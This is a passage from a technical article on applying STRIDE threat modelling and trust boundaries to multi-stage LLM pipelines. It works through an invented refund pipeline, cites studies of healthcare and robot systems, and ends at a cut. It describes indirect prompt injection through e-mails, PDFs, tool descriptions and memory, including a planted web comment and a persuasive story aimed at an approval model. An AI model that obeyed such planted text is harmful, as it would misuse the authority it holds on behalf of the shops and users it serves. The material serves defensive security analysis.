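# Threat modelling LLM pipelines with STRIDE: trust boundaries between stages and the threats that recur

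## What STRIDE is and what an LLM pipeline is

Threat modelling means studying a system's design to work out how someone could attack it, ideally before anyone builds it. STRIDE, one of the best-known aids for this, is a checklist of six kinds of threat that an analyst applies to each part of a system diagram. Two Microsoft employees wrote it in 1999 with operating systems, servers and desktop programs in mind.

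A large language model (LLM) is software that takes in text and generates text in reply. An LLM pipeline is a relatively new kind of program that connects several of these models, often with ordinary code between them, so that the output of one becomes input to another. A security analyst can diagram a pipeline with the same symbols as any other software. The unfamiliar part is that much of the data passed between stages is ordinary language, and a model may follow instructions in text it was given only as data.

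### Four questions

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, reduces threat modelling to four questions. To answer the first, "What are we working on?", the team describes the system, usually with a drawing. The second, "What can go wrong?", is the search for threats. The third, "What are we going to do about it?", covers every response a team might choose, including making a technical fix, dropping the risky feature, passing the risk to someone else, and accepting it. For the last, "Did we do a good job?", the team reviews its own analysis.

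Adam Shostack, a consultant who ran Microsoft's threat modelling methods in the 2000s, arrived at this wording between 2006 and 2014 and dislikes paraphrases of it. For example, a team that asks what it is "building" may think it must analyse the whole product each time, including the finished parts, when it only needs to look at what it is changing now.

STRIDE helps answer the question "What can go wrong?". It also helps somewhat with the next question, because each category has its usual remedies. For example, a team that has found a spoofing threat knows to look at how the system checks identity.

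### The six categories

Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) introduced the list in *The threats to our products*, a memo dated 1 April 1999 that recommended it to every Microsoft product team. The memo appeared in an internal company journal, and the public could not read it for over a decade. Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE* calls the memo revolutionary because it was the first work to structure the process of finding threats; papers of that period typically had experts think hard and then share their results. Shostack (2008) gave a fuller public account of the method in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, which traces STRIDE to the 1999 memo.

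Kohnfelder and Garg distinguish between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks. A threat is any event, malicious or not, that could harm the system. A vulnerability is a flaw that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit that flaw. Because STRIDE is a list of threats, an analyst can apply it to a design before anyone has written code.

Each STRIDE category is the failure of a property that a secure system should have. The first two columns below list the categories and their matching properties, taken from *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues in Microsoft's developer magazine.

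| Threat | Property it violates | Meaning | Ordinary example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Pretending to be someone or something else | A fake login page collects a user's password |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code without the right to do so | An intruder edits a file on a server |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | A customer denies sending an unsigned e-mail |
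| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to people with no right to see it | A company's customer list appears on a public website |
| Denial of service | Availability | Making a service slow or unusable | A flood of traffic crashes a website |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Gaining powers that nobody granted | A user with a limited account becomes an administrator |

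The definitions have widened a little since 1999. The memo's first category was the spoofing of *user* identity, but *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) also covers the impersonation of things, such as a website or a Windows library file. The wider definition is more useful for pipelines, where an attacker may well imitate another program. The memo's definition of elevation of privilege already fits pipelines. It includes an intruder who becomes an administrator, and also a server that performs privileged operations for an unauthorised user, even though nobody's user account changes.

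The categories overlap. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges that someone who gains administrator rights can then tamper with data. Hernan and colleagues discuss an attacker who deletes a salesperson's machine from a list, so that the salesperson can no longer register sales. They classify this as tampering, concede that it could equally count as denial of service, and tell readers not to worry much about the terminology. This seems right for a checklist, because an analyst who files a threat under the wrong heading has still found it.

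### Data flow diagrams

The usual drawing for this work is the data flow diagram, which security analysts borrowed from software engineering. It has four kinds of element:

- An **external entity** is a person or system outside the team's control, such as a customer or another company's service.
- A **process** is running code.
- A **data store** is data at rest, for instance a file or a database.
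- A **data flow** is the movement of data between two other elements, whether by a function call or a message over a network.

For security work, analysts add trust boundaries, dotted lines between parts that differ in who can influence them or what they are allowed to do.

Microsoft chose these diagrams, according to Shostack's 2008 paper, because engineers find them easy to understand and because many attacks involve data moving through a system. A typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements. Hernan and colleagues add some rules for catching errors in a diagram. Every data store needs something that writes to it, and if nothing reads from a store, the analyst has probably left out a reader. Data also needs a process to carry it from a person to a store.

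### STRIDE per element and per interaction

Asking all six questions of every element takes a long time, and some of the questions make little sense for some elements. A network message, for example, has no privileges to raise. Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard at Microsoft went through records of past security flaws and worked out which threats tend to affect each kind of element. Their work led to the method Microsoft calls STRIDE per element. It replaced brainstorming sessions, which could work for experts but were hard to repeat and gave no assurance of completeness.

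| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| Process | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Data store | | ✓ | if it is a log | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Data flow | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |

Published versions of the mapping disagree about whether repudiation applies to data stores. Hernan and colleagues leave it out. Shostack adds it in 2008 for stores that serve as logs, since an attacker who deletes the log also deletes the proof of what happened. A table in *Final Architecture Specification of security, privacy, and incentive mechanisms* (2009) includes it for every data store, but the engineers on that project then rejected the standard mapping for their own system and assigned spoofing and repudiation to data flows.

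That is legitimate because the table summarizes one company's experience of flaws serious enough to need a software update, and Shostack explicitly does not claim that it applies everywhere. An empty cell means that Microsoft seldom saw the problem there, though it may still occur.

The other main variant, STRIDE per interaction, has the analyst examine the diagram one pair of communicating elements at a time. Suppose one program writes a recommendation and a second program approves or rejects it. An analyst working per element considers the approving program alone and asks whether someone could spoof it, tamper with it, and so on through the six letters, while one working per interaction looks at the point where that program receives the recommendation and asks whether the recommendation really came from the first program and whether anyone could have changed it on the way. Hernan and colleagues,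 writing about STRIDE in general, give a reason to examine these interactions: threats frequently appear only when someone joins systems together, because each system was built on assumptions that the combination breaks.

It is still unclear whether the second variant finds more threats in practice. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018) tested both variants in a controlled experiment with 110 students. Precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, was 0.62 for STRIDE per element and 0.58 for STRIDE per interaction. The groups did not differ significantly in precision or in the number of correct threats per hour, but they did in recall, the share of existing threats that they found.

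In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the exercise with 45 master's students, nearly all working in pairs, who analysed a home monitoring system. The study did not measure recall.

| Average per team | Per element (12 teams) | Per interaction (10 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 5.33 | 5.90 |
| Wrong threats | 11.25 | 9.50 |
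| Precision | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Correct threats per hour | 2.5 | 3.57 |

The small advantage now favoured the other variant, and again it was not significant. Mbaka and Tuma also tested for equivalence and could not establish it, so the data cannot show that the variants differ or that they are the same. This is hardly surprising with so few teams, when one pair alone handed in 63 wrong threats. Most of the students were also new to threat modelling, so the result is weak evidence about experts. In both experiments, students reported fewer repudiation and elevation of privilege threats than threats of the other four kinds, whichever variant they used.

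### How a pipeline works

A pipeline consists of stages, each with its own prompt (the model's instructions), inputs, permissions, and output. Anything that one stage produces for another to use is an intermediate result, such as a record, summary, plan, score, or approval. Passing an intermediate result to the next stage is a hand-off. In the simplest arrangement, which Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls prompt chaining, each model works on the previous one's output, and the developer can add checks in ordinary code between stages.

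The orchestrator determines which stage runs next. It may be fixed code, which runs the stages along paths that a programmer wrote in advance, or a model, which breaks the task down as it goes and passes the pieces to other models. Some designs combine the two, such as a model that sorts incoming messages into a few categories, each with a fixed path. Anthropic recommends fixed paths where predictability matters and model-driven control where nobody can foresee the steps. An analyst can diagram every route that data may take through a fixed orchestrator, but when a model is in charge, the route depends partly on text, and anyone who can influence that text may be able to influence the route.

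Stages often exchange results through a common store, called the shared state, instead of sending them to each other directly. LangChain's *Graph API*, the documentation for the LangGraph framework, describes a typical design in which the state is a set of named slots. A stage reads the state and returns updates, and by default a new value overwrites the old one. Any stage can write to any slot, including slots outside the inputs that its developer declared for it. If the option is enabled, the framework also saves copies of the state between steps, called checkpoints, and an interrupted run resumes from the saved copy. A diagram with an arrow straight from one stage to the next would therefore be misleading, because the later stage reads whatever the slot holds when it runs, and any earlier stage could have written that value.

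### Prompt injection

Conventional software mostly keeps instructions separate from data, and attackers have long exploited the places where it doesn't. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Prompt injection is named after this attack. The attacker writes text that a model should treat as data, but the model treats it as an instruction.

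*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes the cause in terms of sets. Let D be the tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) that come from outside sources, and I the tokens that the operator wrote as instructions. A proper boundary would keep the two sets disjoint (D ∩ I = ∅), but the model receives D ∪ I, a single body of text in which both kinds of token have the same type. I think the notation slightly understates the problem, because even if the sets were disjoint, the model would still need a reliable sign of which set each token came from.

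In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into a chat with the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places it in content that the model will read while working for someone else, such as an e-mail, a web page or a document. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026), a checklist of threats specific to LLMs, gives a harmless example from Shostack's company website, where a comment contains a request for any LLM that summarises the page to praise his training courses.

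The planted text need not look like a command. Shostack imagines a model that approves expense claims and receives a hotel bill with a story about a kindly grandmother who found it wiser to approve her employees' unusual expenses than to argue. With no other controls, he expects a 2026 model to approve the bill. He reports no test of this, but the example shows why a filter for suspicious commands would miss some attacks. He calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable" and is especially critical of designs that rely on the model to judge whether its input is safe. On his account, the model's powers set the limit on the damage. That limit is harder to find in a pipeline, because a model that can only write a record may be writing it for a stage that can do much more.

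### An invented example: the refund pipeline

The following pipeline is invented, but its task is realistic, since Anthropic lists issuing refunds among the actions customer support systems can carry out. A customer e-mails a shop to claim a refund and attaches a PDF, perhaps a receipt. Four stages process the claim, always in the same order.

1. The **Extractor**, a model, reads the e-mail and the PDF and writes a claim record.
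2. The **Assessor**, a model, reads the record and the relevant company files, and writes a recommendation with reasons.
3. The **Reviewer**, a model, reads the recommendation and approves or rejects it.
4. The **Payer**, which is ordinary code, pays the refund through a payment provider and e-mails the reasons to the customer.

The diagram has two external entities (the customer and the payment provider), four processes (the stages), and three data stores (the shared state, the company files and a run log). Fourteen data flows connect them.

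| Flow | From | To | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer | Extractor | E-mail and PDF |
| 2 | Extractor | Shared state | Claim record |
| 3 | Shared state | Assessor | Claim record |
| 4 | Company files | Assessor | Company information |
| 5 | Assessor | Shared state | Recommendation with reasons |
| 6 | Shared state | Reviewer | Recommendation with reasons |
| 7 | Reviewer | Shared state | Approval or rejection |
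| 8 | Shared state | Payer | Decision, payment details and reasons |
| 9 | Payer | Payment provider | Payment order |
| 10 | Payer | Customer | E-mail with the reasons |
| 11–14 | Each of the four stages | Run log | Record of what the stage did |

For simplicity, the drawing leaves out one process, the few lines of fixed code that start each stage in turn. It also has two gaps under the rules of Hernan and colleagues, because it shows nobody writing the company files and nobody reading the run log. In a real shop, staff would do both, and a full model would include them.

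Even for a pipeline this small, the per-element table produces 80 combinations of element and threat to consider. External entities account for 4, processes for 24, stores for 10 (the run log adds repudiation to the usual three threats) and data flows for 42, more than half the total.

The customer has no chat window, so any prompt injection by the customer is indirect and enters through flow 1. The Extractor is the only model that reads the e-mail itself. But if it copies a sentence from the PDF into the claim record, the Assessor reads that sentence too. If the Assessor then quotes it among the reasons, the Reviewer, whose approval releases the money, also reads it.

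## How to draw a language model in a data flow diagram

The refund diagram shows each model stage as a process, but an analyst could justify using either of two other symbols. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which suggests a data store. Many companies rent their models from an outside provider, which suggests an external entity. The choice matters because the per-element table assigns different threats to each symbol.

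### Process, data store or external entity

| The Reviewer drawn as | Threats to consider | Threats lost, compared with a process |
|---|---|---|
| Process | S, T, R, I, D, E | None |
| Data store | T, I, D | S, R, E |
| External entity | S, R | T, I, D, E |

In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025) drew the model behind a medical question-answering assistant as a process, because it actively works on users' input and the team runs it on its own servers. They also considered how this choice fit with the rest of the architecture.

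Drawing it as a store would have dropped two threats that they wanted to keep. One was spoofing, since an attacker could pose as a component that legitimately sends prompts to the model. The other was elevation of privilege, since badly configured access controls could let the model reach data or actions that nobody meant it to have. (They assign repudiation to every data store, so they would not have lost that one.)

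A provider's model used over the internet would be an external entity in the diagram, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats. For example, an attacker could redirect the traffic to a fake model, and poor logs would make it hard to establish what the real model had answered.

Renting a model removes the tampering cell where an analyst would have looked for prompt injection, but does nothing to prevent the attack. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) studies a robot that takes its plans from a cloud-hosted model. It draws the model as an external entity, treats all its answers as untrusted, and looks for the missing threats in the neighbouring flows and processes. The outgoing prompt combines mission details, session history and safety rules in one message, which the provider may keep. The returned plan may be correctly formatted but still dangerous,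 for example if it orders the robot to drive at full speed in a confined space.

A rented model in the refund pipeline therefore needs both a process and an external entity. The Reviewer remains a process and represents the shop's code that assembles the prompt and handles the reply. The provider becomes an external entity, with one flow to the Reviewer and one flow from it. If the whole Reviewer were drawn as an external entity, the diagram would show an outsider writing to the shared state with no process in between.

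### The healthcare assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi based their design on openCHA, an open-source framework for health assistants. A patient or doctor types a question into a web application. The Task Executor prepares the question and fetches patient records and outside information. The Task Planner then divides the work into steps and exchanges messages with the language model until the answer is satisfactory. Both components keep their intermediate results in a store called the Data Pipeline.

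| Kind of element | Number | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| External entity | 5 | User, translator, knowledge base, outside AI and analysis models, third-party model repository |
| Process | 7 | Web application, healthcare platform, Task Executor, Task Planner, language model, model deployment, performance monitoring |
| Data store | 4 | Patient database, Data Pipeline, model store, metrics and logs |
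| Data flow | 33 | Connections between the above |

With repudiation assigned to every store, this diagram yields 167 combinations of element and threat. Nagaraja and Bahsi lacked the space to cover them all, so they work through one element of each kind, which covers 15 combinations.

| Element | Main threats found |
|---|---|
| User (entity) | S: stolen or reused passwords, infected devices. R: missing audit trails, shared accounts |
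| User to web application (flow) | T: prompt injection, messages altered in transit. I: eavesdropping, questions that draw out memorised data. D: floods of requests |
| Data Pipeline (store) | T: altered patient data, misleading metadata. R: deleted log entries. I: weak encryption or access control. D: floods, very costly queries |
| Language model (process) | S: fake model updates, an impostor Task Planner. T: direct and indirect prompt injection. R: altered logs that hide malicious prompts. I: leaked patient or training data, harmful scripts in the output. D: floods, very complex prompts. E: weak access controls that let an attacker change the model's parameters |

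Nagaraja and Bahsi list prompt injection twice, as tampering with the user's flow and as tampering with the model, because each location suggests a different defence. The security team can filter what users send, and the people responsible for the model can train it to reject malicious prompts. Nagaraja and Bahsi do not list prompt injection under the Data Pipeline, although text stored there can also end up in a prompt.

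Nagaraja and Bahsi leave the supplier's contract to deal with poisoned training data and rule out fine-tuning, which is further training on the team's own data. They also set aside the risk of users relying on false answers, and assume that the model's outputs are trustworthy. That last assumption is hard to reconcile with their trust boundaries, where data from the model is untrusted. The later robot study drops it.

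In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) analyse the same assistant again, this time allowing for fine-tuning, and build attack trees from the threats. They name eight zones, and the 2025 paper lists what the zones contain.

| Zone | Contents |
|---|---|
| User | Patient or doctor |
| Healthcare Platform | Healthcare platform, patient database |
| External Resources | Translator, knowledge base, outside AI and analysis models |
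| Orchestrator | Task Executor, Task Planner, Data Pipeline |
| LLM Interaction | Language model |
| External Communication | Third-party model repository |
| Model Management | Model deployment, model store |
| Data Logging | Performance monitoring, metrics and logs |

The list omits the web application, the first component to receive a user's text. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat flows between zones as possible attack paths and assume that flows within a zone are secure. Because the Task Planner and Task Executor share a zone, nothing they pass to each other is treated as a possible attack path.

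### Whether models need new symbols

An AI agent is a model that can choose actions, such as calling outside software. *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), a post by the security firm Bishop Fox, argues against giving an agent any single symbol because it is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. One component may treat the agent as a trusted insider while another has to treat it as a possible attacker.

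Bishop Fox accepts that STRIDE alone is enough for simple cases. Its example is a travel assistant that only looks up approved vendors and employee profiles in an internal database. Replacing the assistant with conventional software would hardly change the threats. STRIDE alone is no longer enough when the assistant also deals with airlines' systems and the company's approval process.

Shostack, by contrast, holds that ordinary data flow diagrams need no extension for language models. He applies STRIDE to the whole system and his own checklist, PHANTOM-B, to the parts that involve the model. He also describes a student who called an LLM-generated diagram "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries, which suggests that analysts can make mistakes even with the existing symbols.

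Shostack's argument is stronger on the question of symbols. A process is already subject to all six threats, so drawing an agent as a process omits none of the threats that would apply to a store, flow or external entity. But a single symbol hides where each threat applies. "Tampering with the agent" might mean changing its weights, its instructions, its memory or an incoming message, and different people can reach each of these. Drawing the parts separately solves this, though some are easier to separate than others.

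**Prompts.** The robot study represents a prompt with three standard symbols. A data store holds the standing instructions and safety rules, a process called the Prompt Builder combines them with the current task, and a data flow carries the result to the model. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* also tells teams to map how their system constructs prompts. The refund diagram omits prompt construction, so an analyst using it would never consider who can edit the Reviewer's instructions. Adding a data store for the prompts, with a flow to each of the three models, fixes this.

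**Tool descriptions.** The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools. A tool's server sends the application the tool's name, description and accepted inputs, and the model uses this text to decide when and how to call the tool. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used STRIDE and a severity scoring method to find 57 threats across five components, including the model. They rated malicious instructions in tool descriptions the most serious threat on the application's side. Five of the seven applications they tested did not check descriptions for such instructions before use.

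Ordinary symbols can show this if the description has its own arrow, but a single arrow labelled "tool call" would hide it. The per-element table is less helpful here, because it has no tampering cell for a server drawn as an external entity, and a malicious server does not need to alter its description in transit. Huang and colleagues place the harm in the model's processing of the description, so the analyst should look for it under tampering with the receiving process.

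Long-term memory is a data store that one run writes to and a later run reads from. The standard data store symbol can represent it but doesn't show how long an entry lasts. Nagaraja and colleagues point out that malicious text saved in the robot's memory could affect every later plan that draws on it, with no further action by the attacker. An analyst can note on the diagram who writes each entry and when it expires.

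The role of actor is harder to separate from the model. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024) recommends treating language models as potential attackers and denying them anything the designer would deny an attacker. Data flow diagrams have no symbol for a process that may turn hostile, but a trust boundary around the model conveys much the same warning.

*ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) argues that unpredictable components require a new or adapted form of threat modelling. Its proposed method still begins with a diagram made of the usual four elements, but adapts the lists of threats and the tools for applying them.

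### Flows that exist only at run time

An orchestrator that is itself a model is harder to draw, because nobody knows in advance which stages it will call. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a tool that derives diagrams from source code. In the paper's example, one agent searches the web and may hand the task to a second agent, which can send e-mail. Nobody can tell from the code alone whether the search, the hand-off or the e-mail will happen in a given run, so the tool records every transfer that the program permits.

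Wang and colleagues write each possible transfer as a triple (*a*, *g*, *t*). Here *a* is the agent that starts the transfer, *t* is the agent or tool that receives control, and *g* is a check along the way, such as a person's approval. If there is no check, the symbol ⊥ takes the place of *g*. The example contains these two triples:

- (research agent, ⊥, operations agent)
- (operations agent, approval, send e-mail)

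Wang and colleagues ran the tool on 5,399 real programs and found 238 cases in which untrusted input could influence a powerful tool.

Recording possible transfers goes beyond a standard data flow diagram, which shows where data can travel but not the order of events. In the refund pipeline, fixed code makes the Reviewer run before the Payer. If the shop replaced that code with a model as the orchestrator, flows 1 to 14 would look the same, even though the model might call the Payer first. The analyst would have to add the orchestrator and its flows, and record (orchestrator, ⊥, Payer) as a possible transfer. The threat is that a customer's text causes the orchestrator to skip the review.

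A model may follow instructions that reach it as data, so *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) treats the movement of information and the choice of the next action as one thing, which it calls task flow. Shostack's position still holds, because an analyst can keep the ordinary diagram and attach a list of permitted transfers, but the diagram alone is no longer enough.

To draw every permitted flow, the team must also know all the parts of the system. *SOK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents' supply chains, describes agents that choose tools and data sources as they work, so nobody can list them all beforehand. Even a known tool may change. According to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a server may behave differently after an audit because MCP does not require servers to sign their tool descriptions or fix them to a version. For workflows that change during a run, *Agentproof* (2026), which describes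 a program for checking agent workflows, says the team can either repeat the check after each change or forbid changes.

A provider may also create flows that its customer cannot observe. In the robot study, the cloud-hosted model can call outside services while it prepares a plan, and the robot's operator has no record of these calls. Nagaraja and colleagues draw these flows, although both ends lie outside the operator's system, because a malicious reply from one of these services could shape the plan.

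### How the list grows and how analysts shorten it

The number of questions in a per-element analysis follows from the number of elements:

N = 6P + 3S + L + 3F + 2E

P is the number of processes, S the number of data stores, L the number of those stores that serve as logs, F the number of data flows and E the number of external entities. For the refund pipeline, this gives the 80 questions counted earlier. The next table shows how each of several changes would affect that number by itself.

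| Change to the refund pipeline | New elements | New questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory for the Assessor | 1 store, 2 flows | 9 | 89 |
| A store of prompts for the three models | 1 store, 3 flows | 12 | 92 |
| A fifth stage that reads and writes the shared state and keeps a log | 1 process, 3 flows | 15 | 95 |
| An outside provider for the three models | 1 entity, 6 flows | 20 | 100 |
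| A model as orchestrator, with flows to and from each stage and a log | 1 process, 9 flows | 33 | 113 |

Each further stage of the simple kind adds another 15 questions. The list grows much faster if every stage can send messages directly to every other, since *n* stages then have *n*(*n* − 1) flows between them. Four stages have 12 such flows, which produce 36 questions, and eight stages have 56, which produce 168. A shared state avoids this growth, but partly by combining several questions into one. If any stage can write to any slot, as LangGraph allows, the single question about tampering with the store has to cover every possible writer.

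Analysts can shorten the list of threats by merging components. The healthcare study merges openCHA's Prompt List into the Task Executor and its Response Generator into the Task Planner, which simplifies the diagram but removes the flows between the merged parts. Analysts can also combine threats that share a cause. Nagaraja and colleagues found repudiation threats at every boundary crossing in the robot system and traced them all to the lack of tamper-evident logs, so they discuss the threats only once. Analysts can also leave a threat for someone else to address, as the healthcare study does with poisoned training data.

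Dropping threats because they seem unlikely is risky. In a post about threat modelling for AI, Microsoft warns that a one-in-a-million interaction may occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. It recommends ranking threats by the severity of the harm and using likelihood to choose the response.

Examining only the flows that cross a trust boundary usually saves the most work. The robot diagram has 26 flows, but its analysis concentrates on six crossing points that involve 14 of them. If the shop put its four stages and three stores in one zone, only flows 1, 9 and 10 would cross the boundary, and the list would fall from 80 questions to 47. The analyst would then skip flows 2, 3, 5 and 6, which can carry the customer's words from the Extractor to the Reviewer.

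## Where trust boundaries fall between stages

Whether an analyst can safely skip those four flows depends on what counts as a trust boundary. Security writers have used the term since at least 2003, but their definitions differ on whether it applies between two parts of one program running under the same account, which is the case that matters most here.

### Definitions of a trust boundary

In his 2008 paper, Shostack describes a trust boundary in the classic way, as a place where the two sides operate at different privilege levels. For example, a request crosses a trust boundary when an ordinary program asks the operating system kernel to open a file. According to *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Swiderski and Snyder called them "privilege boundaries" in a 2004 book and also drew them between parts whose actions require different levels of trust.

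Read strictly, trust boundaries could fall only between separate accounts, machines or networks. McCamant, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, teaches that boundaries should enclose a system's "principals", such as hosts, user IDs and network segments. A refund pipeline that runs as one program under one user ID would then have a single trust zone.

Other definitions start from distrust. Microsoft's 2007 post *Threat Modeling, once again* places a boundary between two components wherever one doesn't trust the other. This always includes a change of privilege level, but two components at the same level can also have a boundary between them. Hernan and colleagues take a similar view and call boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of a diagram, because trust depends on the task. People trust a dentist with their teeth, but probably not with their car's spark plugs. Similarly,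 the shop could trust the Extractor to copy a date from a receipt but not to decide who gets money.

Shostack (2026), in *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, drops the word "trust" because some of his students got stuck on it. He notes that people use "boundary" for a location, for the policy that should apply there, and for the technical system that enforces the policy. In the refund pipeline, the hand-off from the Extractor to the Assessor is a location. A suitable policy might be that the claim record contains only facts about the purchase, and the enforcing system might be code that checks the record. The pipeline has neither, so a dotted line across this hand-off would mark a place where both still need to be added.

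### When a check passes but the receiver needs more

Kim, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps*, give a more formal definition. They call a zone a trust domain, meaning a set of components that the design treats under one security policy and one set of assumptions. A boundary runs from domain D<sub>i</sub> to domain D<sub>j</sub> if the two are distinct and the design allows at least one artifact *A* (a message, file, token or other input) to cross:

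TB<sub>i,j</sub> ⟺ (∃A : D<sub>i</sub> → D<sub>j</sub>) ∧ (i ≠ j)

The direction of data flow across a trust boundary matters because each side receives different things and needs different assurances about them. An analyst can tell domains apart by their policies, privileges, the resources they can reach, or what they assume about incoming data. The definition doesn't require domains to have separate accounts.

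Kim and colleagues are mainly interested in checks that work correctly and still don't protect the receiver. They write Φ(A) for the assertions that a successful check establishes about the artifact, and R<sub>j</sub>(A) for what the receiving domain needs to be true. A semantic gap exists when the second does not follow from the first:

Φ(A) ⊭ R<sub>j</sub>(A)

Suppose the shop adds code to check that every claim record has a name, a date and an amount in the right formats. The Assessor also needs the amount to match the receipt and the text in the record not to work as an instruction, but the format check ensures neither. This is a semantic gap in Kim and colleagues' sense. Without the added code, they would record a missing check instead.

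They distinguish four dimensions of such gaps. The table shows each dimension's share of the incidents studied and an example from the refund pipeline.

| Dimension | What the receiver still doesn't know | Incidents | Refund pipeline example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is really behind the artifact | 64 (85.3%) | The Extractor wrote the record, but the customer supplied a sentence in it |
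| Spatial | Where the artifact or its effects can reach | 62 (82.7%) | The account number is valid, but the account belongs to someone else |
| Interpretation | What behaviour the artifact will cause | 59 (78.7%) | A correctly formatted record contains an instruction |
| Temporal | Whether an earlier finding is still true | 40 (53.3%) | The payment details change after the Reviewer approves the refund |

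Kim and colleagues used 75 publicly reported incidents between 2014 and 2025, after excluding six in which the boundary had no working check. They assigned a dimension only when the public record showed that an artifact crossed a boundary, passed a check, and caused harm through a property the check had not established.

These incidents involve general software such as operating systems, cloud services and network appliances, so the shares don't measure how often LLM pipelines fail in these ways. The selection also guaranteed that nearly every case would fit the pattern. The average incident has three of the four labels, so the ranking of the dimensions is less informative than it looks. The incidents do show that the problem is older than language models. In the Log4Shell attacks, for example, a logging program accepted a well-formed line of text that its users expected to remain inert,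 and the text made the program contact a server the attacker controlled.

A gap in the checks at one stage can also carry over to later stages. In 2020, attackers altered the software build process at the company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 organisations installed the resulting updates. The updates had valid signatures, so each customer's check only reconfirmed the signature, which had already been insufficient at SolarWinds. An analyst using STRIDE would find tampering at both SolarWinds and the customer, and would probably recommend signing the code. Kim and colleagues start once signing has been chosen, ask what the signature leaves unproven, and put the extra control where that gap first appears. In the refund pipeline, this favours checking the Extractor's output as it leaves the Extractor rather than when the Payer is about to send money.

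### Why a hand-off is a boundary

The argument for drawing a boundary between two model stages has three premises:

1. A stage's output can carry instructions from its input.
2. The next stage cannot reliably tell instructions from data.
3. The next stage can do things that the source of that input may not.

When all three conditions hold, an outsider can use the next stage's authority just by supplying text. The hand-off between the stages is then a trust boundary, even if both run in the same program under the same account.

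Instructions can survive between stages even though a model usually rewrites its input. The Extractor produces a tidy record, for example, but that record can still have a field for the customer's explanation. Brauchler (2025), in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk for the security firm NCC Group, describes pollution flowing downstream through preprocessing in JSON, a common format for structured data, and even through models that screen text for other models. Kim and colleagues observe something similar in conventional software, where a later check accepts an unverified claim because it arrives from an approved sender. There is good reason to doubt that instructions survive when a stage's output has no room for free text, a case discussed below.

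Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. The telephone network once had a similar weakness. It carried control commands on the same channel as callers' voices, so people could operate it by whistling. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) recounts that the fix was to redesign the switch and give commands a separate channel. Developers of language models can mark the data or train the model to give it less weight. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects that these methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't make one.

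Screening can catch most attacks, but some still get through. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, tested it on a system in which a model recommends responses to security alerts. The model alone recognised 25% of 200 adversarial inputs. Screening with additional model calls raised this to 94.5%, missing 11 inputs, and wrongly blocked only one of 1,000 harmless log lines. All 200 adversarial inputs came from published collections or were adapted from them. An attacker who studies a particular shop's pipeline can keep trying new wording, or use a persuasive story like the one in Shostack's expenses example.

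When assessing a stage's authority, an analyst should count what it can cause as well as what it can do directly. The Reviewer has no access to money and only writes "approved" or "rejected", but its approval makes the Payer act. A confused deputy is a component that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone can fully remove this weakness.

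The authority premise fails at some hand-offs. If a stage drafts a reply from the customer's own e-mail and shows it only to that customer, a successful injection gains the customer very little. Brauchler recommends creating this situation deliberately by tying every tool call to the user's permissions in ordinary code outside the model's control. The user then cannot gain any extra authority through the model.

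Stages that share one account should not automatically be trusted equally, because the customer can influence what they do without logging in. McCamant's rule about principals suggests a different objection, that there can be no boundary between such stages because the operating system treats them as a single user. Sharing an account is a problem for enforcement, since the operating system will not stop the Assessor from doing what the Reviewer may do. The shop must therefore write its own checks or give the stages separate accounts.

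Shostack wrote in 2008 that trust boundaries were one of the main causes of complexity in Microsoft's diagrams, and his 2026 post adds that they can make a system slower and less flexible. In the test by Koutidis and colleagues, screening raised the median time per call from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. A faster screening arrangement took 0.18 seconds but caught only 58% of the attacks. Few teams would bother with screening if every hand-off needed it.

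The shop can draw a boundary without screening every message with another model. A few lines of code can check an amount against a limit. Hernan and colleagues imagine a theorist who would ignore flows inside a boundary and a practitioner who replies that anything can fail. They sympathise with both, and choose to spend more time on the flows with greater exposure. An analyst therefore needs a way to tell which flows are more exposed.

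### The least trusted input

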